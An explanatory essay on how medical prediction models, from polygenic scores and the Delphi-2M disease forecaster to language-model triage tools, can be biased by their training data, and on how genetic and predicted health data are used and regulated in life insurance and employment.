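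Training an algorithm to predict cost as a label for need would normally count as indirect discrimination, which a health service can justify if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Controlling spending might qualify as part of such an aim, but the service would struggle to show necessity because Obermeyer and colleagues demonstrated that another label finds sicker patients with the same data.

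The law is least settled on models that in effect reconstruct a trait such as ethnicity from other data. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company, CHEZ, which had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, even though the rule named only a district. A model that has learned a proxy for ethnicity has no reasons in that sense, but Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that direct discrimination covers more of these cases than lawyers tend to assume, because the law does not require a motive. If they are right, accuracy would be no defence for such a model.

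Data protection law can make racial disparities harder to detect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process data on racial or ethnic origin only on specific grounds, and many European hospitals do not record it. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions only because the American hospital had asked its patients about their race.

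## Training data that leave people out or repeat old bias

Even with a sound label, a model can fail patients who are scarce in its training data. Polygenic scores are the clearest case, because researchers have derived most of them from people of European descent. *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations* found that 67 per cent of studies in the field's first decade, from 2008 to 2017, included only people of European ancestry, while 3.8 per cent studied African, Hispanic or Indigenous groups. Europeans still made up 95.2 per cent of all participants in genome-wide association studies by February 2023, according to *Ancestry, race and ethnicity*.

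### Why a score loses accuracy in another population

Most variants in a polygenic score do not cause disease. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a harmless variant often accompanies a harmful one nearby. An association study that reads only some positions in the genome picks up the harmless variant, which geneticists call a tag variant. Each generation cuts and rejoins the blocks in new places, so how reliably a tag variant accompanies the causal variant depends on a population's history.

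Suppose each copy of a causal variant adds 0.30 to the log odds of a disease. In the training population, 95 per cent of chromosomes with the tag also carry the causal variant, as do 5 per cent of those without it. The study gives the tag a weight of 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.27. If the figures in another population are 60 and 40 per cent, each copy of the tag should add only 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.06, but the score still adds 0.27, more than four times as much. De La Vega and Bustamante (2018), in *Polygenic risk scores*, attribute part of the distortion to the design of genotyping arrays, the chips that determine which positions a study reads.

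Variants can also be common in one population and rare in another. A variant with frequency p and effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of a trait. That is 0.48β² at a frequency of 40 per cent but about 0.04β² at 2 per cent, so a study in a population where the variant is rare will probably overlook it, even if it matters a great deal where it is common. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from blood counts. The Duffy-null variant is strongly associated with the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. It is so rare in white British people that a score trained on their data left it out. The score then predicted above-average neutrophil counts for African American participants, although people of African ancestry tend to have fewer neutrophils.

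The same variant can also have different effects in different surroundings. One that makes people smoke more heavily will raise the risk of lung cancer only where people smoke. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, estimated that differences in tagging and variant frequency explained 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy that European scores lost in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. The remaining 20 to 30 per cent has other causes, including different effects of the same variant.

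### How far accuracy falls

In 2019, Martin and colleagues compared polygenic scores for 17 body measurements and blood tests across populations. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* reports that the predictions were 4.9 times less accurate in African populations than in European ones, and 2.5 times less accurate in East Asian ones. At those ratios, a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance among Europeans would explain about 4 per cent among East Asians and 2 per cent among Africans.

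Ding and colleagues showed that the accuracy of genetic scores declines gradually as a person's DNA differs more from that of the training group, whereas averages of this kind suggest a sudden drop between groups. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 UK Biobank participants labelled white British and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. For each person, they calculated how far the person's DNA lay from the centre of the training group on 20 axes that capture the main patterns of genetic variation. Accuracy fell as this genetic distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.95 across the traits.

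Among the Los Angeles participants of European ancestry, accuracy was 14 per cent lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. Accuracy in that most distant tenth was about the same as in the closest tenth of Hispanic participants. About 6 per cent of participants fitted none of the usual ancestry groups, and their estimated accuracy for height ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. A clinic that looks up one accuracy figure per ethnic group would therefore misinform many of its patients.

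Accuracy here means how well the score estimates a person's inherited tendency, which is easier than predicting the trait itself. The team also assumed that variants have the same effect in everyone, so it calls its figures upper limits.

Distance from the training group also shifted the scores themselves for 82 of the 84 traits. For 30 traits, the scores shifted in the opposite direction to the trait. In UK Biobank, for example, participants more distant from the training group had spent slightly longer in education but had lower genetic scores for it. A difference in average score between two ancestry groups is therefore poor evidence of a difference in their inherited tendencies.

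*Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) used data from several ancestry groups to build scores that predict taking up smoking, then tested them in All of Us, a large American research programme. Each score was less accurate for people more genetically distant from the group it was built from. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for the European score but only −0.33 for the African one, perhaps because a weaker score has less accuracy to lose.

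Pooling data from many ancestries does not always produce the best polygenic score. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* (2026) drew on data from 110,000 Africans and tested several scores on 3,180 people in Malawi. The score built from Southern African data, the nearest population, did best, explaining 0.11 per cent of the variance in kidney function, compared with 0.007 per cent for the score from a multi-ancestry analysis. Even the best score is useless for an individual patient, and the evidence that it predicts anything is weak (p = 0.037).

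### What one threshold does to two groups

Suppose a clinic serves two groups of 10,000 people, and 1,000 people in each will develop a disease. People who stay healthy have an average risk score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Those who will develop the disease average 1.0 in group A but 0.4 in group B, so the score predicts less well in group B (an AUC of 0.61 instead of 0.76). The clinic offers a scan to everyone who scores above 1.0.

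| Rule | Future patients scanned | Future patients missed | Healthy people scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, score above 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 1,428 |
| Group B, score above 1.0 | 274 | 726 | 1,428 |
| Group B, score above 1.45 (same absolute risk as 1.0 in group A) | 147 | 853 | 662 |
| Group B, score above 0.4 | 500 | 500 | 3,101 |

The clinic misses 226 more future patients in group B than in group A, although both groups are equally ill and face the same rule. A score of 1.0 corresponds to a risk of about 15.5 per cent in group A, but a person in group B needs a score of 1.45 to reach that risk. Correcting for this difference raises the number missed in group B to 853. When a score carries little information, well-calibrated risk estimates stay close to the average, so few people cross a high threshold.

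The clinic could instead lower the cut-off for group B until it finds half of the future patients there too. It would then scan more than twice as many healthy people as in group A. Lowering the cut-off shifts the harm of a weak score from patients who are missed to healthy people who are scanned unnecessarily, but only a better predictor reduces the overall harm.

### Who is missing from the records

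Training data can differ from a health service's patients in more than genetic ancestry. People who volunteer for medical research tend to be healthier than those who do not. UK Biobank's participants are also whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, as Shmatko and colleagues note in their paper on Delphi-2M. If a disease affects 2 per cent of volunteers but 3 per cent of the population, a model fitted to the volunteers will understate the average person's risk by a third. If scans were offered only to people with a predicted risk of at least 2.5 per cent, that person would not be offered one.

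*AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) reports that older people are often scarce in the data used to build triage software, which sorts patients by urgency. This gap is serious because illness often looks different in old age. An infection that gives a younger adult a fever may make an 85-year-old confused. Practical barriers can also keep disabled people out of the data. UK Biobank asked volunteers to attend an assessment centre, which is hard for someone who is housebound and may be impossible for someone who needs help to give consent.

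Women's records can be less complete than men's, even though women are not scarce in most biobanks. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, cite evidence that doctors diagnose heart disease later in women than in men. Suppose 10 in 100 men and 10 in 100 women have heart disease, but doctors have diagnosed nine of the men and only six of the women. A model trained on these records will estimate women's risk as a third lower than men's. Testing it on other records from the same hospitals will not reveal the error, because those records are missing the same diagnoses.

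### Delphi-2M and the biases of its biobank

Delphi-2M, the model that forecasts more than 1,000 diseases, shows how several of these gaps can combine. Its team held back a fifth of UK Biobank's participants for validation. They then tested the model on later diagnoses among the 471,057 participants still alive in July 2020, and on Danish national registers. The registers cover the whole population rather than only volunteers, so the Danish test gives some evidence about volunteer bias.

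Delphi-2M ranked people by risk almost as well in Denmark as in Britain, with an average AUC of 0.67 in the Danish data and 0.69 in the later British data. The Danish records lacked information on smoking, drinking and weight, which may explain some of the difference. AUC measures only ranking, so a model that understates everyone's risk by a third has the same AUC as one that gets every risk right. Screening thresholds, however, depend on the size of the risk. The Danish test also provides little evidence of how well the model works for ethnic minorities in Britain.

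A more unusual bias comes from the age at which people joined. Most participants were between 40 and 70 at recruitment, though their medical histories go back to birth. Someone who died of cancer at 38 could never volunteer, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment and too few cases of diseases that kill quickly. Recorded mortality jumps from zero at the age when people joined, which is also when staff recorded their weight and habits. Shmatko and colleagues warn that a model can wrongly attribute the jump to the information recorded then. They also consider the model unreliable after age 80, because few participants have records that late.

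Missing hospital records may also distort predictions for diseases other than septicaemia. For all diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicts rates ten times higher on average for people who already have another hospital diagnosis.

The team withheld ethnicity and deprivation from the model and used them only to check its results. Delphi-2M still predicted lower disease rates among white participants and higher rates in deprived areas, matching the pattern in the data, presumably because earlier diagnoses carry much of the same information. The pattern may be accurate for the volunteers, but deprived people who join a biobank are probably healthier than their neighbours who do not, so the model may understate the risk in the places with the greatest need. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that such models may be useful additions to current diagnostic methods but should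 not replace them.

### Prejudice learned from text and records

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on plenty of text about women, Black patients and homeless people, but some of it repeats its writers' prejudices. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence of bias in how clinicians treat pain. In one study, half of the White medical students and junior doctors questioned held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and these trainees judged a Black patient to be in less pain. In an emergency department, 45 per cent of women received an opioid, compared with 56 per cent of men with similar pain scores. A model trained to continue notes written in such places may learn to make the same decisions.

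In a 2024 preprint, Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases, each presented in 24 versions that differed only in the description of the patient. One version gave no demographic details, and the others added a race, income level, housing status, gender identity or sexual orientation. For each version, the models answered four questions: how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, what level of care they needed, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment.

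The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million responses, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models were more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and to advise no further tests for low-income ones. They more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups were advised to have a mental health assessment six to seven times as often.

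Not all of these results suggest neglect. More urgent treatment for a Black patient might even offset a human tendency to undertreat. But unnecessary procedures carry risks, and a doctor who reads that a gay man with chest pain needs a psychiatric assessment may check his heart less carefully. The size of the effect also varied greatly between questions. In the preprint, urgency ratings differed between groups by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 when all models were combined, while mental health advice differed much more.

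Prompting the model helps only partly. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that it reduced the bias in 67 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models in the study.

### What tests in 2026 found

Later studies have had more mixed results, particularly for race. To test for bias in pain treatment, Young and Matthews gave 17 models the same cases but changed the patient's race and sex. They stated race and sex outright in some cases and used only a name in others, in case an explicit label made the model more careful. None of 1,386 comparisons across the models showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings differed by less than one point out of ten. The few differences that held up within a single model favoured Black patients.

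The finding is weaker for opioids, because the first of the study's two experiments could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The models tested included small or older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the flagship models of late 2026.

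ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in 2026, also showed no clear racial bias. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. The study was too small to rule out bias in either direction, since the data fit anything from an 8-point gap against white patients to a 14-point gap against Black patients. The service much more clearly failed to recognise emergencies, sending 52 per cent of them to an appointment within a day or two instead of to hospital.

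Other studies did find bias, mostly in older models. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that emergency triage differed across combinations of sex and race. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) examined three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five models with practising physicians. They rewrote cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain. On cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same, the physicians' average accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and by 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. For several models, changes in tone reduced accuracy more than changes in gender.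 Sensitivity to tone could disadvantage patients indirectly, because anxiety, education and language fluency all affect how people describe their symptoms.

The choice of trait may explain part of the disagreement. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that checked recommendations against what later happened to the patients. It found harmful changes in priority when the notes mentioned homelessness, drug use or psychiatric history, but none for race, language or insurance. Developers may have trained their models against racial bias but not against bias based on other stigmatised traits.

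Measurement is a further difficulty, since language models give different answers to the same question. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran identical cases repeatedly through six models. Depending on the model, between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of pairs of answers disagreed although nothing about the patient had changed. An audit that counts how often a new racial label changes the answer will therefore find some "bias" in a perfectly fair model. For a yes-or-no decision, they showed that:

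expected rate of changed answers = average disagreement without any change + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends intensive care for 50 per cent of White patients and 60 per cent of otherwise identical Black patients. Its answer changes 49 per cent of the time, on average, when the same question is repeated, and 50 per cent of the time when the patient's race is changed. An audit that only counts changed answers would barely detect the ten-point gap. Many earlier audits reported only that count, but researchers also have to check whether the changes run mostly in one direction.

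*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model's explanation may include biased assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or willingness to take medicine, even when its recommendation stays the same. If a doctor copies that explanation into the record, it can influence the next doctor and may later become training data.

### Whether more data can close the gap

Recruiting more widely is likely to improve polygenic scores. Most of the loss of accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured came from differences in tagging and variant frequency, and studies of more varied populations address both. A tag that accompanies the causal variant in one population often does not in another, so comparing populations helps researchers find the causal variant. Ding and colleagues expect more diverse training data to benefit everyone, including Europeans.

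*Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) reports that, in data from South Africa, Uganda and Britain, polygenic scores predicted better when they came from people of similar ancestry to those being scored. Adding diverse data to European studies improved prediction most for haemoglobin concentration and white blood cell count, for which some variants common in Africa have large effects. *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores* (2024) describes scores that researchers in the United States chose and checked for use in patients of varied ancestry.

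East Asian countries have instead built scores from their own biobanks. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) assesses a tool that explains diabetes scores to doctors. Its developers trained it on Korean and Japanese cohorts and checked it on East Asian participants in UK Biobank. This approach works for a country with a large biobank and a fairly uniform population, but it offers little to a British patient with one Korean and one Nigerian parent.

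One argument against relying on more data is that Africa has more genetic variation than anywhere else. The 2023 study found that accuracy differs as much between African populations as between continents outside Africa, so recruiting 100,000 Nigerians would not produce a good score for South Africans. Diverse data may also introduce new errors, because genetic differences between groups often coincide with differences in diet, pollution or medical care, and a model can attribute the effects of one to the other. Larger samples also cannot remove the part of the gap that arises because variants have different effects in different environments.

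Developers who cannot recruit participants, and who often have little control over the data they use, can try reweighting instead. If people from deprived areas make up 20 per cent of the population but 8 per cent of a biobank, the developer counts each of them 2.5 times and everyone else 0.87 times. The weighted data then match the population on deprivation. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 volunteers weighted this way carry about as much information as 836 in a representative sample. The loss grows quickly as groups get smaller, because a few people have to represent many.

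Weighting also corrects only for traits the biobank recorded. Giving deprived volunteers more weight cannot make them resemble deprived people who were too ill or too busy to take part, and weighting cannot represent a group with no members in the data.

Synthetic data have a similar limit. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate artificial medical histories and trained a second model only on these. The second model reached an average AUC of 0.74 on real participants, compared with about 0.76 for the original. This is useful for privacy, because researchers might share artificial histories more freely than real ones. But the histories came from a model of UK Biobank's volunteers, and they reproduce its patterns. Generating 100,000 artificial patients over the age of 80 would therefore teach a developer nothing new about how people of that age fall ill.

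More data can narrow the accuracy gap in polygenic scores if they come from groups the training data leave out and researchers record environments as well as genes. More data will not correct missing diagnoses or prejudiced medical notes unless someone also measures health independently of those records, for instance by testing a random sample of people, whether or not they have seen a doctor. Ding and colleagues' method lets a laboratory report how accurate a score is likely to be for each person. This would not improve the prediction, but it could stop a doctor from relying on a low score to reassure a patient whose DNA is unlike the training data.

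## How predicted risk is used against people in insurance and work

An accurate prediction can still harm the person it concerns if someone else acts on it. A woman who learns at 30 that she carries a BRCA variant can have yearly scans or preventive surgery, but a life insurer that sees the result can refuse to cover her, and an employer can hire someone else.

Life insurers assess each applicant's risk before they issue a policy, a process called underwriting. They may offer standard terms, charge a higher premium, exclude claims for certain illnesses or refuse cover. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), a review of how British insurers use genetic tests, explains that insurers usually make this assessment only once, though the policy may run for 50 years or more. They therefore have a strong interest in forecasts of distant illness. *Genetic Data Governance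 in Crisis* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) points out that genetic data would also let insurers estimate risk for young applicants with almost no medical history.

Insurers can ask applicants for test results or find them in medical files, and some now offer tests themselves. In 2024 the American life insurer MassMutual began offering its customers free genetic testing by Genomics plc. According to Ramanan and colleagues, MassMutual stressed that it would not receive individual results, but its assurance about premiums covered only current policies.

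Employers also have reasons to predict which workers will become ill. Illness causes absence, and in the United States it raises costs for the many employers that pay for their staff's health insurance. Around 2000, the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe secretly ran genetic tests on employees who had claimed compensation for carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve injury of the wrist. A positive result might have let the company attribute an employee's injury to genes instead of work. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and in 2002 the company agreed to pay up to $2.2 million.

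### The insurers' argument from adverse selection

Adverse selection, also called anti-selection, occurs when customers know more about their risks than the insurer does, and those at high risk buy more cover at a price meant for average risk. Suppose 1,000 people each buy £100,000 of life cover for a fixed term. Fifty carry a genetic variant that gives them a 20 per cent chance of dying within the term, and the other 950 have a 2 per cent chance. The insurer expects 29 deaths, 10 among carriers and 19 among the rest, so it charges everyone £2,900 before costs and profit.

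Suppose the 50 carriers take a test, keep the result private and double their cover. Expected payouts rise from £2.9 million to £3.9 million, and the insurer has to charge £3,714 for each £100,000 of cover. This is poor value for non-carriers, whose expected claims are £2,000 each. If 300 of them cancel their policies, the price rises to £4,400, and more may leave.

The size of the effect depends on how many people have a high risk and how high it is.

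| People at higher risk | Their chance of dying | Everyone else's chance | Price if nobody knows | Price if they double their cover | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 20% | 2% | £2,900 | £3,714 | 28% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 20% | 2% | £2,090 | £2,179 | 4% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 3% | 1.9% | £2,010 | £2,100 | 4% |

The second row resembles a rare single-gene disorder, and the third a polygenic score that identifies many people with a slightly raised risk. In both cases, the price changes little even if everyone at higher risk takes the test and acts on the result. The Actuaries Institute's *The use of genetic testing results in life insurance* adds that the effect depends heavily on how well insurers can already judge risk from family history and lifestyle. Many carriers of serious variants have a parent who fell ill, so an insurer may charge them more without seeing a test result.

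Britain offers the best real-world evidence on adverse selection, though it is indirect. Insurers there agreed in 2001 to stop using nearly all predictive genetic test results. They have not applied to use any further test in over 20 years, and the government's review found them largely content with their protection against customers who know more about their own risk than insurers do. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* (Tiller, Otlowski and Lacaze, 2017) cites independent modelling that found no significant effect on the market. Neither the insurers' experience nor the modelling measures how much cover people buy after a bad result. Few healthy people took genetic tests in those years, but the NHS now plans to test more of them, so adverse selection could grow, especially for very large policies and strongly predictive tests.

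### Solidarity and the fear of testing

In *Japanese insurers' attitudes toward adverse selection and genetic discrimination*, Iida and Muto (2020) surveyed 100 insurance employees and found that they were concerned about actuarial fairness rather than profits. Actuarial fairness means that each customer pays in proportion to the claims the insurer expects them to make.

Advocates of solidarity argue that nobody chooses a BRCA variant, so healthy people should share its cost. Many countries already apply this principle to healthcare. In Australia, for example, private health insurers may not use genetic test results against applicants, but life insurers could until 2026. The dispute is over whether life insurance is more like healthcare or an ordinary commercial product. Life insurance is hard to regard as optional for a parent whose family depends on one income.

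Fear of insurers may also stop people from taking tests that could save their lives, or from joining research. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* lists this fear among the reasons for the American law. Avoided tests can cost insurers money too, since someone with a genetic risk may develop a cancer that scans or surgery would have prevented. In 2018, an Australian parliamentary committee considered it more important to spare consumers a duty to disclose their results than to prevent adverse selection, according to *Study protocol*, the plan for a research project on Australian insurers.

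### What insurers' records and surveys show

*Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013) reviewed more than 20 years of studies and found clear individual cases of discrimination, but most of the studies were too weak to show how common it was. Australia has since produced unusually detailed evidence, because its life insurers could legally use test results and had to report each case to their trade body.

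Barlow-Stewart, Liepins and colleagues (2018), in *How are genetic test results being used by Australian life insurers?*, obtained records of 548 applications from 2010 to 2013 in which the applicant disclosed a genetic test. In 165 of these, the applicant had no symptoms of the adult-onset disease in question and the test alone determined the decision. Insurers gave standard terms to all 139 people with negative results, including four who had previously received worse terms because of their family history, and to 20 of the 23 people with positive results.

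The last figure is less reassuring than it looks. Nineteen of those 20 people had a variant for iron overload or blood clots, for which there are simple treatments. Only four positive results concerned other conditions, and three of the four led to worse terms:

- A 24-year-old woman with a BRCA2 variant obtained disability income cover that excluded every kind of cancer.
- A 45-year-old woman with Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel and other cancers, faced similar exclusions and a higher premium.
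- A 33-year-old woman with a variant that causes progressive stiffness and weakness in the legs could not get cover at all.

The fourth, a woman with a BRCA1 variant, received standard terms because she had already had preventive surgery. Insurers also refused all three applicants who were waiting for a test result or planning a test. One was a man with a family history of Huntington's disease, who might not have carried the variant that causes it.

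In 2019, Australian insurers adopted a voluntary moratorium on using genetic test results for policies below certain limits, such as A$500,000 of death cover. Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues (2023), in *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*, surveyed 367 people who had taken a genetic test or could have taken one. Of the 151 who might have applied for life insurance, 53 reported difficulties because of their results. Insurers had refused 23 people, and financial advisers had told 14 that they would not get cover.

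Twelve people said the difficulty arose after the moratorium began. One was a 43-year-old woman with a BRCA2 variant who had never had cancer. An insurer refused her death cover without explanation, although she had had her ovaries removed and was having regular breast scans. *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* reports 27 later interviews, in which participants also described insurers that ignored preventive steps, although Australian law required insurers to consider them.

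The survey cannot show how common discrimination is, because the team recruited largely through patient groups and social media, where people with a grievance were more likely to respond. Insurers' records, by contrast, understate discrimination because they omit anyone who never applied. The evidence on whether worries about insurance deter people from testing is even weaker. Only 14 respondents who had not taken a test answered that question, and half of them said these worries had influenced them. One said that "at the moment it is better to be in the dark".

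The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance annual report 2024* records 7,453 test results reported to insurers and only three complaints, all resolved. The low number of complaints proves little if people do not know the rules, and 84 per cent of the Australian respondents had never heard of the moratorium. The British government has only anecdotal reports that people delay tests because of insurance, and has promised to gather better evidence.

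### What the laws cover and miss

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) of 2008 forbids health insurers to refuse cover or charge more because of genetic information, which includes family medical history. It also forbids employers to use this information in hiring, firing or promotion. But GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance, and it does not protect people from discrimination based on a disease they already have.

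State laws fill some of these gaps. Florida's law covers all three types of insurance that GINA leaves out. Massachusetts and New Mexico cover life insurance, but Ramanan and colleagues note that both states exempt insurers whose use of genetic data follows "sound actuarial principles". A law with this exemption protects people whose risk an insurer has misjudged, but not people whose risk is actually high.

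Workplace wellness programmes are a weak point in GINA's protection of employees because they can collect genetic information that employees give voluntarily. The Scientist's *House Bill Could Help Employers Dodge GINA* describes a 2017 bill that would have let employers press staff to share this information by offering to cut their health insurance costs by up to 30 per cent. The bill did not become law.

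Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 covers all contracts for goods and services, including life insurance. Nobody may require a person to take a genetic test or disclose a result, and anyone who wants to collect or use a result needs the person's written consent. In *How Old Are You, Actuarily?*, Rud and Uberoi (2025) consider consent a weak safeguard because applicants who do not know the law may feel they have to agree. Only the person who took the test has to consent, though the result also reveals something about their relatives. If a father shares an unfavourable result, an insurer could use it to raise his daughter's premium. Insurers disclose so little about underwriting that Rud and Uberoi could not tell whether this happens.

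Australia has the newest of these laws. Its ban on using genetic test results in life insurance came into force on 8 October 2026, with penalties of up to A$1.65 million (Cueto, *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force*, 2026). Unlike the moratorium, the ban applies to policies of any size. The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) also bars insurers from using the fact that someone plans to take a test. This would have protected the three applicants in the earlier study who were refused.

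The Australian law also deals with much of the criticism of consent in Canada. An insurer may use a genetic test result only if the customer volunteers it, consents in writing and is no worse off for it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that the law also aims to stop insurers from requesting complete medical records that might contain test results. Insurers may still use a customer's diagnosis, even one based on a genetic test, and a relative's diagnosis. A woman whose mother had breast cancer may therefore pay more, which would give her good reason to volunteer a negative result.

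Britain relies on a voluntary code between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Insurers may ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only if the life cover exceeds £500,000. In 2024, 93 per cent of new life policies were below that limit. Insurers may also use the results of diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out a disease in someone who already has symptoms or other signs. The line between predictive and diagnostic tests is unclear. In a government consultation with 57 responses, more than 70 per cent said there were tests they could not confidently classify.

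The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics want Parliament to replace the code with a legal ban covering all insurers and every type of policy. The code does not bind employers, and Britain's Equality Act does not list genetic features as a protected characteristic. A healthy job applicant with a high polygenic score therefore has little protection in Britain beyond data protection law, but GINA would protect the same applicant in the United States.

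### Predictions that need no genetic test

All four sets of rules depend on a definition of genetic tests or genetic information, but AI can predict illness from many other kinds of data. An epigenetic clock is a borderline case. It estimates a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA that influence how active genes are. These marks change with age, smoking, stress and environment. If a 45-year-old's marks resemble those of a typical 52-year-old, the difference suggests a higher risk of illness and early death. *Gene-Centric Laws in the Postgenomic Era* notes that European immigration authorities have proposed using such clocks to check the age of young asylum seekers.

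Rud and Uberoi expect Canadian courts to treat an epigenetic clock as a genetic test, because it analyses DNA. A clock that measures proteins in the blood would not count as one, although it gives an insurer much the same information. In the United States, the ACLU of Florida's *It's Time for Congress to Update Our Genetic Nondiscrimination Law* (2023) warned that epigenetic data can sometimes reveal the underlying DNA sequence exactly, and that no court had yet decided whether GINA covers such inferences.

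Australia's definition is broader and includes the analysis of proteins, metabolites and other "biomarkers" if the purpose is to detect genetic variants or predict disease. An insurer could still argue that a protein clock predicts how long people live, not whether they will develop a disease. The law also does not define biomarkers, so a literal reading might cover cholesterol tests, which insurers have used for decades, or perhaps the heart rate recorded by a watch. The government can settle such questions by regulation.

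Some life insurers already use data from wearable devices. In 2018 the American insurer John Hancock announced that all its life policies would come with a programme that rewards healthy behaviour, which customers can record with a fitness tracker. The tracker collects data during the customer's daily life, without a laboratory test.

Insurers could also use a model such as Delphi-2M, which needs only ordinary health records. They could infer a BRCA variant from early breast scans, which would be proxy discrimination. The British government acknowledges that AI can predict health accurately without a genetic test, but has so far promised only to monitor what this means for the code.

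| Information | GINA (health insurers, employers) | Canada's law (contracts and services) | Australia's law (life insurers) | UK code (insurers that have signed it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive DNA test | Covered | Covered, unless the person consents | Covered | Covered, with one exception |
| Relative's diagnosed illness | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Epigenetic clock | Untested in court | Probably covered | Covered | Unclear |
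| Protein clock | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if it predicts disease | Unclear |
| AI prediction from health records or wearables | Not covered | Not covered | Unsettled | Not covered |

Ramanan and colleagues propose widening the legal definition of genetic data to include anything derived from a biological sample. This would cover protein clocks but not step counts or hospital records. Legislators cannot ban insurers from using everything that predicts death, because that would include age and smoking, and underwriting would end without them. A short list of facts that insurers may use would be easier to enforce than a growing list of forbidden tests. The EU's rules on AI in insurance avoid the problem of definition by regulating how insurers assess risk and set prices, whatever data they use.

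### Blame for predicted risk

Critics of preventive medicine object that it makes individuals responsible for risks with social causes. Participants in the British review of the code increasingly saw a positive test as information that could help a person prevent or manage disease. Such information helps patients who can act on it, but seeing a test this way also makes it easier to blame patients who cannot.

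Rud and Uberoi apply this objection to insurance. They cite evidence that biological ageing varies with social background, and that chronic stress from discrimination, poor housing and limited access to healthcare may affect epigenetic marks. An insurer might treat an epigenetic clock as an objective record of how well customers have looked after themselves. A night cleaner who lives in a damp flat beside a main road would then pay more than an office worker with a gym membership, partly because of conditions she did not choose. Fitness rewards could have a similar effect if she has neither the time nor a safe place to exercise.

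A high predicted risk does not imply fault, and a genetic explanation can even relieve people of blame. Someone with inherited high cholesterol may have heard for years that he should eat better. He can take a statin whatever his diet, and withholding his test result would not improve anyone's housing. Some people also want recognition for managing their risk. One respondent to the survey by Tiller and colleagues, who kept up with screening, said "I should be rewarded for being proactive".

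This defence works well when predicted risk is used to offer treatment, but poorly when it is used to set a price. A health service can invite the cleaner for a scan without asking why her risk is high, and if she misses the appointment it can offer another, perhaps at the weekend. An insurer that gives discounts for attendance charges her more if she misses it, whatever the reason. If an insurer would otherwise refuse to cover a woman with a BRCA variant, it is fair to count preventive surgery in her favour, but a ban on using the test result would spare her from having to prove anything.

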